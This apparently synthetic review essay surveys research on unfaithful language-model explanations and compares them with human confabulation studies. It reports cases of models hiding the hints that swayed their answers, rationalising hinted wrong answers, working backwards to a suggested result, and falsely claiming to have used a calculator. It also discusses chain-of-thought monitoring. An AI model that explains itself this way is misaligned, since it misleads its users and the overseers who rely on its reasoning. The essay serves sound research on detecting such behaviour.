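# The practical value of unfaithful explanations from language models

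## What an unfaithful explanation is and what it might be used for

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, computing each piece from the text before it. When a model answers a question, it can also give reasons for its answer, which are called a self-explanation. Self-explanations are popular because anyone who can read can use them, whereas other ways of examining a network with billions of numerical parameters require specialists and a lot of computing. But the model generates the reasons through the same process as the answer, and nothing guarantees that they describe how it produced that answer. An unfaithful explanation is one that omits or misstates what produced the answer. It may still be useful, but its uses depend a great deal on how it is unfaithful.

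Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from their employer, the AI company Anthropic. In one example, they asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. The researchers found that the model had used a different method internally.

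To trace the computation, the researchers built a more readable substitute for parts of the network, made of about 30 million "features", units that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. They then worked out which features drove which others. They found two parallel paths, neither of which was the carrying procedure. The first path approximated the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 feeding a feature for a sum near 92. The second found only the last digit, using what was in effect a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, which is near 92 and ends in 5.

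Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. A model learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training data, but it learns to add through whatever adjustments make its sums correct, so its explanations need not match how it adds. Their evidence is limited because they traced the paths in a substitute network, got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published the successes. But they also tested some of the paths by intervening in the real model. In one test, the model had to complete the year in a journal citation, which happened to require the same last-digit sum. Swapping the "6 + 9" feature for a "9 + 9" feature changed its prediction from 1995 to 1998, as expected from the lookup-table account.

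The carrying story is perfectly good arithmetic, though. A person who doubted the 95 could check it by following those steps.

### The basic terms

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the answer, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a human reader. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that the way developers build models favours plausibility. They say that training on a large amount of human writing, and then on human ratings of the models' replies, encourages explanations that people find coherent without similarly encouraging accuracy about the computation. Plausibility also varies with the reader. In an example from *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), a medical explanation full of technical terms may convince a layperson while a doctor spots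 its flawed reasoning.

Neither property is the same as getting the answer right. A model can accurately report the bad reasoning that led it to a wrong answer, or give a right answer with a made-up account of how it got there, as with 36 + 59.

A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer is fixed, so it cannot have caused the answer. The carrying story is a clear example, because the model had already written 95. A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Developers now train many models, called reasoning models, to write long ones. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that even a chain of thought can be post-hoc, if the conclusion was already inevitable when the model began to write.

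### Three ways to be unfaithful

An explanation can leave out a factor that influenced the model's answer. Suppose a prompt mentions that a Stanford professor favours option A, and the model switches its answer to A but discusses only the subject matter in its reasoning. Every sentence of that reasoning might be correct, even though it never mentions the professor's view.

An explanation can name a factor that played no part, as the carrying story does. In another output that Lindsey and colleagues collected, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to work out the cosine of 23,423 and wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the researchers saw no sign of a real calculation in the traced paths, only what looked like a guess, though they could not rule out some computation that their method misses. People also give sincere but ill-grounded reasons for their own choices, which psychologists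 call confabulation.

Or the steps can be idle: the model writes them out, and the answer would have been the same had they said something different.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, offer definitions that help to keep these failures apart. Call the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A. They ask three things of a faithful chain:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the condition is that a reader who has the chain is in little doubt about the answer.
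- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. Here I is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. Once the reader has the chain, the prompt should add almost nothing about the answer.
- Necessity: altering C changes A.

Leaving out the professor breaks completeness, because the prompt still holds information about the answer that the reasoning lacks. Idle steps break necessity. The conditions are independent, so a chain can meet one and fail another. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found real cases in which the chain of thought steered the model's answer without faithfully reflecting the model's reasoning. An explanation that invents a cause could meet all three conditions. For example, if a model says it used a calculator and then states a number, that text may fully determine the final answer, and changing the number would change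 the answer, even though there was no calculator.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava) treats an omission as incompleteness rather than unfaithfulness, which results from compressing a computation spread across a whole network into a line of prose. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes a much harsher view of what a chain of thought can offer.

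### How the text and the answer can be connected

Three causal arrangements could underlie these failures. The text may produce the answer. The text and the answer may both come from a shared cause, such as a bias that the prompt introduced, without either affecting the other. Or the model may base the text on the answer.

Experimenters can tell the first two apart by interfering. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, treat the instruction (Z), the reasoning text (X) and the answer (Y) as three variables, and estimate the effect of the text as

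ATE = E(Y | Z, do(X)) − E(Y | Z)

ATE stands for average treatment effect, E(Y) is in practice the model's accuracy, and do(X) means that the experimenters overwrite the reasoning themselves instead of letting the model write it. In mathematical problems, they replaced numbers in the reasoning with random digits while keeping the instruction fixed. Then they kept the reasoning fixed and added a line to the instruction that suggested a wrong answer. If only the first change lowers accuracy, the reasoning produces the answer, which they call a causal chain. If only the second does, the reasoning and the answer have a common cause, and they say the model is "explaining" and not "reasoning". Sometimes both changes matter (full connection) or neither does (isolation).

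In a follow-up paper, *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on OpenAI's GPT-4 and on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The figures are the share of problems each model got right.

| Model and task | Model's own text | Text partly randomised | Wrong answer suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, addition | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.826 |
| GPT-4, multiplication | 0.816 | 0.040 | 0.848 |
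| DeepSeek-R1, addition | 0.996 | 0.278 | 0.978 |
| DeepSeek-R1, multiplication | 0.990 | 0.652 | 0.982 |

GPT-4 barely relies on its written steps for addition. Scrambling them hardly changes its score, while a stray suggestion in the prompt lowers it by 17 points. For multiplication, it depends almost entirely on its written steps, so it makes little sense to ask whether GPT-4's explanations are faithful in general. DeepSeek-R1 depends on its written steps in both tasks. It also produces a longer stretch of private thinking before those steps, but randomising that thinking made almost no difference (0.994 on addition). Fu and colleagues attribute the stronger dependence on written steps to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Models that had only learned to copy the reasoning of larger ones did not show it.

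This scheme has no separate category for text inferred from the answer. Any post-hoc explanation may be of this type, since the model's answer is already in its context when it starts to explain. A chain of thought can also contain such text. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required finding the cosine of 23,423 and multiplying it by 5, and told it that a person had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The internal trace showed the model working backwards from the suggested 4 and the coming multiplication by 5 to an intermediate value of 0.8, which it then wrote down as though it had computed the cosine. When the researchers varied the suggested answer, the model's reasoning changed each time to reach it. On a square root that the model could compute, it arrived at the correct value whatever the person had suggested.

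How useful the text is to a reader depends on how it relates to the answer. If the text produces the answer, editing the text changes the answer. If the text and the answer share a cause, editing the text doesn't change the answer, but the text may still help the reader work out what that cause was. Text that the model inferred from its answer is the least useful of the three, because a reader who already has the answer could often have made up much the same story.

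### How researchers measure it

For most answers, nobody can observe how the model reached them, so researchers look for behaviour that would make no sense if the explanation were faithful. They mainly use three methods.

The oldest of them, introduced by Turpin and colleagues in 2023, involves planting a hint. In one version, as Agarwal and colleagues describe it, Turpin and colleagues rearranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct answer was always the first option. The models became more likely to choose the first option on new questions, even when it was wrong, and changed their explanations to fit. In one item, the model had to judge whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible. With the options in one order, it called the sentence plausible because throw-ins are common in football. With the options swapped, it called the sentence implausible, saying that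 midfielders do not usually take throw-ins. Neither explanation mentioned the order of the options, which was the only thing that had changed.

Chen and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models in 2025. The hints included a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in fake metadata, and a note that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. They kept the cases in which the hint had influenced the answer and counted how often the chain of thought mentioned it. Anthropic, where the work was done, reports averages of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. It learned to do so on more than 99% of the prompts, but in most of the test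 settings it mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time, and it often argued that the wrong answer was right.

These percentages vary with the model and with how mentions are counted. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave the same kinds of hint to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, in 41,832 runs, and found that they acknowledged an influential hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates almost 13 percentage points apart. Young also searched the outputs for keywords that acknowledge the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the private reasoning but only about 28.6% of the final replies.

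Hint tests yield data only when the hint changes the model's answer. If a model ignores the hint, there is no influence for its explanation to omit, and the trial drops out. As developers train models to resist hints, the usable trials become fewer and less typical. Some later Claude models still follow hints, but less than their predecessors did, particularly when the hint is wrong. Anthropic has described its hint tests as unworkable on these models, which was too strong. Correct hints are a poor substitute for wrong ones because they can count only on questions the model gets wrong without help. A strong model gets few questions wrong, and it would have answered some of those correctly on a second attempt anyway. A low count of unmentioned hints may therefore show that a model is hard to sway, without showing much about whether it would disclose the influences that do sway it.

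The next method corrupts the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions, cut its chains of thought short after each sentence, and asked for an answer each time. On three sets of school-level science questions, the full chain changed the final answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. Inserting a mistake into the chain and letting the model continue from there ranked the tasks in almost the same order. One likely reason is that the model did not need to write out its reasoning for the easy questions. On the easiest science set it scored 96% with or without a chain of thought, while on AQuA the chain raised its score from 28% to 43%. Larger models, which can do more without writing out steps, also relied less on the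 written steps in most tasks. This method detects reasoning text that does not affect the answer, but, as Lanham and colleagues note, it cannot show that the text a model does rely on is complete or accurate.

The last method compares a model's answers to reversed questions, without a planted hint or any editing. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of factual questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and, in a separate conversation, "Is Y bigger than X?" A model that says No to both has contradicted itself, so its two explanations cannot both describe a rule it applies consistently. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash said that the Ajay River in India is not south of a salt flat in Argentina, correctly placing the two in different hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually said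 No again, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

Because a single wrong answer doesn't show that a model is unfaithful, the researchers collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model's answers to the whole group of similar questions leaned towards Yes or No, and the errors were in the same direction. Across 4,834 pairs, the rate ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Earlier versions of the study had reported rates of 3.2% to 19.6%. The rates fell because the researchers removed ambiguous questions, which shows that unclear questions can easily make a model look unfaithful.

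The paper also raises the possibility that rewording a question changes which facts the model retrieves, and that those facts are the real basis for its answer. This cannot explain every case, because in a typical model about 18% of the unfaithful pairs used the same facts both times and changed only the argument. The explanation remains possible for the rest.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentions an influential hint only a quarter of the time, yet it almost never contradicts itself when a question is reversed. These results are compatible because the first covers only cases in which the hint changed the answer, while the second covers every question, most of which the model gets right. A person deciding whether to rely on an explanation needs to know both how often a hidden influence affects the answer and how often the explanation would reveal it.

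### What an explanation might be for

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging self-explanations by their actionability, or how much they help someone make a better decision or take an effective step. They add that people cannot safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is too broad a claim if "acting" covers everything people do with explanations. At least six uses should be distinguished, because each requires something different from the text.

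- Predicting behaviour. The reader wants to know what the model will do with the next question. Counterfactual simulatability is how well an observer who has read an explanation can predict the model's answers to altered versions of the question, and one way to score it is normalized simulatability gain, the share of the observer's possible improvement that the explanation delivers. The text need not have caused the answer for this. It has to vary with whatever did.
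- Detecting misconduct. An overseer reads the reasoning for signs that the model has cheated, say by using a leaked answer. Omission is the failure to fear here. Some invented detail elsewhere in the text does little harm so long as the cheating shows.
- Debugging. A developer wants to find the cause of an error and remove it, and an explanation that names the wrong cause sends the developer to the wrong place. Anyone who believed the carrying story would look for Claude's addition errors in a carrying step, and would probably find nothing there to repair.
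- Steering. Here someone edits the reasoning, or feeds a corrected explanation back, in order to change what the model does. With GPT-4's multiplication there is something to take hold of. With its addition there is next to nothing.
- Checking an answer. The reader treats the explanation as an argument and asks whether it holds up, which is a question about the facts and the logic, and the origin of the text hardly enters into it. The carrying story passes. But a polished argument for a wrong answer can lead to overreliance, that is, accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and Arcuschin and colleagues accordingly think chains of thought better suited to discounting bad answers than to certifying good ones.
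- Contesting a decision. Someone whom an automated system has refused a loan needs grounds to appeal against. If the stated grounds are not the ones that counted, the applicant can rebut every one of them and still be refused.

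## Arguments over whether an inaccurate account can be useful

A fluent but wrong explanation can make readers think they know why a model answered as it did, whereas readers with no explanation would at least know that they don't. Barez and colleagues worry about this false confidence. They imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the written reasoning reports "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who trust the text will try to work out why the car failed to detect the cyclist. Without the text, they might have considered the possibility that the car detected the cyclist but misclassified it.

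Barez and colleagues count a chain of thought as faithful only if it meets four conditions: every step must matter, the reasoning must disclose every critical cause, the answer must depend on the reasoning and not on some ulterior factor, and the reasoning must be sound, meaning that it follows proper standards such as those of logic. The first two resemble the necessity and completeness conditions of Jia and colleagues. The soundness condition fits badly with the others, because Barez and colleagues call all four jointly necessary but concede that faithfulness does not strictly require soundness, since a model can itself reason incorrectly. The disclosure condition is less demanding than it looks, because a chain only has to cover the causally important parts of the computation.

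They expect current models to keep failing these conditions. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, does much of its work in parallel. Given 24 ÷ 3, it may simultaneously recall a memorised answer, find the answer in the 8 times table and carry out the division. A single line of prose can describe at most one of these routes. If an experimenter blocks one route, another can take over, which would explain why deleting a written step often changes nothing. They acknowledge that much of this evidence comes from small models, but think the architecture makes the problem likely to persist in larger ones.

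Their practical advice is milder than their title. They recommend that people keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but test them before treating them as explanations, which they think many researchers fail to do. They also consider some failures worse than others. Reasoning that rationalises a biased answer is actively misleading. Reasoning with a silently corrected error is partly useful. For example, a model that miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct 13 without comment, still reaches the right perimeter. Reasoning that omits a shortcut is "lossy, not false", and useful once someone has validated it. They put Claude's account of 36 + 59 in this last group, which is too generous, because Claude described carrying, a different procedure from the one it used. A lossy account would be "I estimated the total and looked up the last digit".

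Barez and colleagues also consider the reply that an inaccurate account can still be a useful proxy. Suppose a model reaches a correct diagnosis by copying it from similar cases in its training data, but explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation helps the doctor understand and verify the diagnosis. Barez and colleagues accept this, but answer that such explanations may lead to over-trust and hide systematic errors. Both points are right, because the doctor can verify this patient's diagnosis without learning whether copying will work for the next patient.

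### Explanations as arguments

Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that self-explanations can be highly actionable even when their faithfulness is questionable, provided that people read them as arguments to assess and not as reports of how the model decided. A court likewise assesses a barrister's case without asking whether she believes it. In their medical example, the model sets out the clinical evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis and leaves the decision to the doctor. Several models could also argue different sides of a question.

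Taken literally, their warning that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon" undermines their main claim, because if we doubt that self-explanations are faithful, we must also doubt that it is safe to act on them.

The conflict mostly disappears if one asks what the person using the explanation is acting on. A doctor who prescribes a drug because the explanation pointed to a shadow on a scan is acting on the patient. She needs the shadow to be there and the explanation's interpretation of it to be right, and she can check both. Someone who retrains the model or appeals against its decision is acting on the model or its output, and needs to know what actually produced the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues also recommend self-explanations for auditing, debugging and contesting automated decisions, and their warning is correct for those uses. It also applies when a language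 model puts the technical output of a separate explanation method into plain words, which is another use they propose. They acknowledge that a fluent distortion may be worse than no explanation in that case.

A weakness of reading explanations as arguments is that the reader has to be able to judge them, and user studies are needed to show how well people do that in practice. Even a capable reader sees only the evidence that the model selected, though asking for the evidence on both sides helps. The paper proposes that self-explanations are highly actionable, but it is an opinion piece and doesn't test this claim with experiments.

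### How much the tests prove

Both papers start from the view that self-explanations are often unfaithful. In September 2024 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, argued that the evidence for this was weaker than researchers tended to assume. Since nobody knew how a language model reached its answers, researchers were testing something easier than whether its written reasoning was accurate: whether the answer depends on the written reasoning alone, as in the diagram

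question → reasoning → answer

A model can fail this test and still give an accurate account. On an easy question, the model may work out the answer before writing anything, then report that work in both its reasoning and its answer. A model can also pass the test with a misleading account, for example by hiding its real argument in code within the reasoning.

The essay uses a thought experiment to illustrate the problem with corruption tests, such as those of Lanham and colleagues. An experimenter asks you which language people speak most in Paris, then takes control of your voice and makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian. You regain control just in time to give the final answer. The test counts you as unfaithful if you say "French", because that contradicts what the experimenter made you say, and as faithful if you say "Italian", which you know is false. Similarly, a model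 that ignores corrupted reasoning on an easy question may do so simply because it can answer correctly without that reasoning.

nostalgebraist also points out that researchers who study the inside of networks meet the same difficulty. When they disable one component, another often compensates, and they do not conclude that the components are deceptive. Written reasoning has the advantage that anyone can read it. And when a model needs many steps in sequence, the results have to pass through the text, so the text is part of the computation. The essay does expect unfaithful reasoning wherever training penalises a model for revealing its real reasons.

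The Paris example is a good argument against corruption tests on easy questions, but it does not apply to hint tests, in which nobody writes any of the model's reasoning for it. The essay originally said that in the experiment by Turpin and colleagues, the reasoning stayed roughly constant while the answer changed. nostalgebraist later withdrew that description but kept the overall conclusion. The correction is a larger concession than keeping the conclusion suggests, because the reasoning changed along with the answer, as in the throw-in example.

 

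People leave things out of their explanations too, as the essay stresses, and the psychologist Fiery Cushman has called human rationalisation a "useful fiction". Barez and colleagues give three reasons for holding models to a higher standard. First, in critical fields, others can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, but people often use a chain of thought without checking it this way. Second, training can teach a model, deliberately or by accident, to keep its objectives out of its written reasoning. Third, researchers may inspect a model's internals in ways that would be unacceptable with a person. The point about training is the strongest, and nostalgebraist largely agrees with it.

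The essay's claim that nobody knows how a model reaches its answers is also dated. Researchers have since traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached its answers to a handful of prompts and compared the traces with the model's written explanations, some of which were wrong.

### Omission and unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava use experiments to argue against hint tests. They gave hints to three small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on three sets of multi-step reasoning questions. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought failed to mention the hint at least 80% of the time. The researchers then ran other tests on these apparently unfaithful chains.

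In one test, the researchers replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. When the prompt included a hint attributed to a professor, this changed the answer in roughly 20–40% of cases for Llama-3.2-3B and mostly in under 20% for the other two models. In another test, they trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains they could examine contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. This is a lenient test, because a chain needs only one such step to pass.

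They also sampled many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* responses mentions the hint. This chance reached nearly 90% at *k* = 16 for Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint. They infer that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, which can be fixed by letting the model explain more. The inference is weak because the same result could occur if each response had only an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint. The chance of at least one mention in 16 would then be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%, but a user who reads one response would still see no mention of it 87% of the time. Extra samples made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or conveyed by black squares next to the correct option.

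Their causal analysis is more persuasive. Let *p*(*x*, *c*) be the probability that a model gives the hinted answer after reading question *x* and reasoning *c*. Write *x*ₕ for the question with the hint added, and *c*ₕ for the reasoning that the model produces when it sees the hint. Averaging over questions, they compute

direct effect = E[*p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)]

indirect effect = E[*p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)]

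The direct effect comes from adding the hint while keeping the original reasoning. The indirect effect comes from substituting the reasoning written under the hint while leaving the hint out of the question. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for every model and task, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor, so the hint affected the answer partly through the reasoning. With the metadata hint, which gives away the answer, the direct effect was generally larger.

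In the published version, from July 2026, Zaman and Srivastava add reasoning models and conclude only that a missing mention of the hint does not by itself prove unfaithfulness, which is correct. Barez and colleagues reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness remains dangerous. How much the distinction between incomplete and unfaithful explanations matters depends on the use. Someone who wants to steer the model gains from knowing that its reasoning affects its answer, but an overseer looking for the hint misses it either way.

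### Measuring without a known answer

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They study explanations that identify the inputs behind a decision. One common test keeps only those inputs and checks whether the model still supports its decision. Another deletes them and checks whether that support falls. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone with a missed payment or a bankruptcy, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the missed payment passes the first test, because a missed payment is enough for a refusal, but fails the second, because the model would still refuse the applicant over the bankruptcy. They conclude that the general idea of faithfulness leaves some choices open, and that the purpose of the explanation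 should help to settle them.

Herrewijnen and colleagues raise further problems with tests that alter the input. A model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, and removing a comma can change its answer, so a change after an edit need not reveal much about its reasoning. A model may also keep predicting a review's sentiment after an experimenter has deleted every word that expresses sentiment, though they note that this can be evidence of unfaithfulness if the explanation cited those words.

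One way to check a faithfulness metric is to build cases in which the right verdict is known. Zaman and Srivastava, in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, do so by editing facts stored in a model. For example, an edit might make a model treat the singer Rihanna as a lawyer, so that it answers that she is not a singer. A good metric should then rate an explanation that calls her a lawyer as more faithful than one that calls her a researcher, because only the first fits the edit. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) also check faithfulness metrics against a constructed ground truth. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that the verdicts of both approaches depend on the particular tasks and interventions used. It also reports that training a model to score better on one faithfulness metric does not consistently improve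 its scores on others, so a developer who announces a more faithful model may only have improved its score on one metric.

### A constructed example

In a hypothetical case, one hundred people apply for loans. The model that assesses them decides by postcode alone, but according to its explanations, it approves anyone who earns above a certain amount.

| | Income above the line | Income below the line |
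|---|---|---|
| Favoured postcode | 55 approved | 5 approved |
| Rejected postcode | 5 refused | 35 refused |

The income rule gives the right prediction for 90 of the 100 applicants. Without an explanation, an observer would do best to guess "approved" every time, which would be right for 60. The explanation therefore adds 30 correct predictions out of a possible 40, a normalized simulatability gain of 75%.

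Now take an applicant from the group of 35, who has a low income and lives in a rejected postcode. The lender tells her that her income is too low. She finds a better-paid job, applies again from the same address, and the model refuses her again. The same would happen to all 35. In the table, only 5 of the 60 people with high incomes were refused, or about 8%. If everyone's income rose above the line and nobody moved, the model would refuse 40 of the 100:

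P(refused | high income) ≈ 0.08

P(refused | do(high income)) = 0.40

An inaccurate account can help people predict a model's decisions but fail as a guide to changing them. An explanation that cites income can predict the decisions if income usually correlates with whatever determines them, but changing income will change a decision only if income is what determines it.

The explanation also becomes a worse predictor when applicants act on it. Once the 35 have raised their incomes, the income rule is right for only 55 of the 100 applicants, which is worse than always guessing "approved". An experiment could reveal this problem in advance, depending on the test cases. On new applicants from the same population, the rule would still be right about 90% of the time. If the experimenter instead moved each applicant's income to the other side of the line and left the postcode unchanged, the rule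 would be right for 10 out of 100.

A loan officer who reads the explanation as an argument gets a different result again. Low income is a reasonable ground for refusing a loan, so she may well endorse 35 of the 40 refusals. Only the five refused applicants with high incomes would give her a reason for suspicion. If postcode correlates with ethnicity, she will have approved discriminatory refusals because the explanation gave an acceptable reason for them.

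### Two senses of "faithful"

Researchers would disagree about whether the income explanation is faithful, because they use the word in two senses. Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it matches the model's internal mechanism, which the income explanation plainly does not. Others call an explanation faithful if it supports correct predictions of the model's behaviour, as this one does for ordinary applicants. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure faithfulness by whether self-explanations help an observer predict a model's answers to related questions, and find that they consistently do. That result is compatible with most of what Barez and colleagues say. Lyu (2024), in *Faithful and Useful Explanations by Large Language Models*, avoids the ambiguity by using "faithful" only for explanations that match the mechanism and treating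 usefulness as a separate goal.

Using an explanation to detect a particular kind of behaviour is closer to the predictive sense of usefulness. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI models, asks whether a chain of thought contains enough information for developers to monitor a model, rather than whether it contains everything that influenced the answer.

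Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that evidence of faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or the reverse. In their first case study, a model analysed computer code for security flaws. The researchers found a direction in its internal activity that corresponded to identifying a flaw. Removing that direction changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, which suggests that the stated step had some connection to the answer. Yet a jury of three language models, which saw the code, the reasoning and a reference answer, graded only 42% of the analyses correctly. Always choosing the most common grade would have scored 53%. In the second case study, a monitor correctly identified which answers a hint had changed, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed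 to isolate a compact mechanism.

Neither case is conclusive. In the first, the internal effect was barely distinguishable from chance, and the jury had to judge whether the analysis was correct, which is hard even when the reasoning is faithful. In the second, a rule based only on the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the reasoning may have contributed nothing. The recommendation that researchers state which property they have tested is still sensible.

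Some would keep the mechanistic sense of faithfulness even for oversight. The post *What faithfulness metrics should general claims about CoT faithfulness be based upon?* (2025) objects to defining faithfulness purely by what a monitor can detect, because reasoning could let a reader predict an action while hiding the most important reasons for it. Those reasons matter when circumstances change. An observer who relied on the loan model's income explanation would have no warning that the refusals would continue unchanged if incomes rose.

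## Experiments on people who misreport their own reasons

Psychologists were collecting unfaithful explanations from people decades before language models existed. They usually influence a person's choice in a way that only the experimenter knows about, then ask the person to explain it. In one experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but they explained their choices by differences in quality, and nobody mentioned position. When the experimenters suggested that position might have mattered, nearly all the shoppers denied it.

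Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often do not know what caused their behaviour, and explain it with common-sense theories about why people do things. If so, even a correct explanation would usually be an inference that an onlooker could have made just as well.

Split-brain patients show this kind of inference unusually clearly. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat severe epilepsy. Each half sees only one side of the visual field, and in most people only the left half controls speech. In a trial reported in 1978, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, then asked him to point to related pictures. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left, which the right hemisphere controls. He explained that the claw went with the chicken,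 and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that could speak had no information about the snow, so it must have worked out a reason from what was now in front of him.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found something similar in healthy people in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On some trials they used sleight of hand to swap in the other photograph, and participants noticed at the time on only 13% of these. On the rest, they explained a choice they had not made. One man who had picked a woman without earrings said that he liked earrings. Researchers call this choice blindness. It is stronger evidence than the stocking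 experiment, because earrings that appeared only in the rejected photograph cannot have been his reason for choosing the other one.

### How common the effect is

Choice blindness also occurs outside the laboratory, but people catch more of the switches when they care about the subject or can taste the difference. In a supermarket experiment in 2010, Hall, Johansson and colleagues switched jams and teas after shoppers had chosen between them, and the shoppers detected up to a third of the switches. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites a survey on moral issues in which people detected 33% to 50% of reversed answers as they explained them. It also cites measurements of pupil size by Grassi and colleagues (2025), which suggest that some people notice the switch but don't mention it.

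How often people invent reasons in daily life is less certain. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, writes that they do it "all the time", but commentators dispute this in several of the 26 replies printed with his paper. The psychologist Tom Stafford points out that the measured effects are small. In one experiment that Cushman relies on, researchers picked one of two holiday destinations at random, and participants came to believe they had unconsciously chosen it themselves. Their liking for it rose by about 0.07 points on a six-point scale. In two classic experiments on how people adjust their attitudes to fit their actions, attitudes shifted by about 11% and 13% of the scale.

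Stafford also questions the stockings experiment. Position had an effect only in the pattern across many shoppers, which no single shopper could observe. When a psychologist asks people to explain a preference among identical stockings, they may reasonably give an implausible answer because the question is impossible to answer.

Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer think that people invent reasons mainly when the options are nearly equal, and that stated reasons usually guide judgement. In one study, 81% of people said it would be wrong to push a man to his death to save five others, and nearly half of them gave the reason that the man was not involved in the situation. In a second study, the man had tried to kill the five, and only 27% thought it wrong to push him. This is a better test than asking whether an explanation sounds right, because the researchers changed the fact that the explanation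 cited and the answers changed with it.

Cushman replies that laboratory effects should be small, because there is nothing to learn from a choice that an experimenter assigned at random, so a sensible person will infer little from it. He may be right, but then these experiments don't provide strong evidence for his own theory.

### What invented reasons do to the people who give them

Invented reasons can change what a person later believes. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Thomas Strandberg and colleagues asked 140 people for their opinions on political issues and secretly reversed some of the answers. They asked one group only to confirm the altered answers and the other to give arguments for them as well. Participants corrected about half of the reversals. Both groups' opinions had moved towards the false answers when measured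 later in the session and a week afterwards, but the group that gave arguments had moved considerably further. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same result.

So the arguments had an effect beyond that of the false record, though not on everyone. Philip Pärnamets, Johansson and Hall report that some people in their experiments accept a false choice, defend it, and later make their original choice again as if they had never argued against it. Others accept the false choice but sincerely say they have no idea why they made it.

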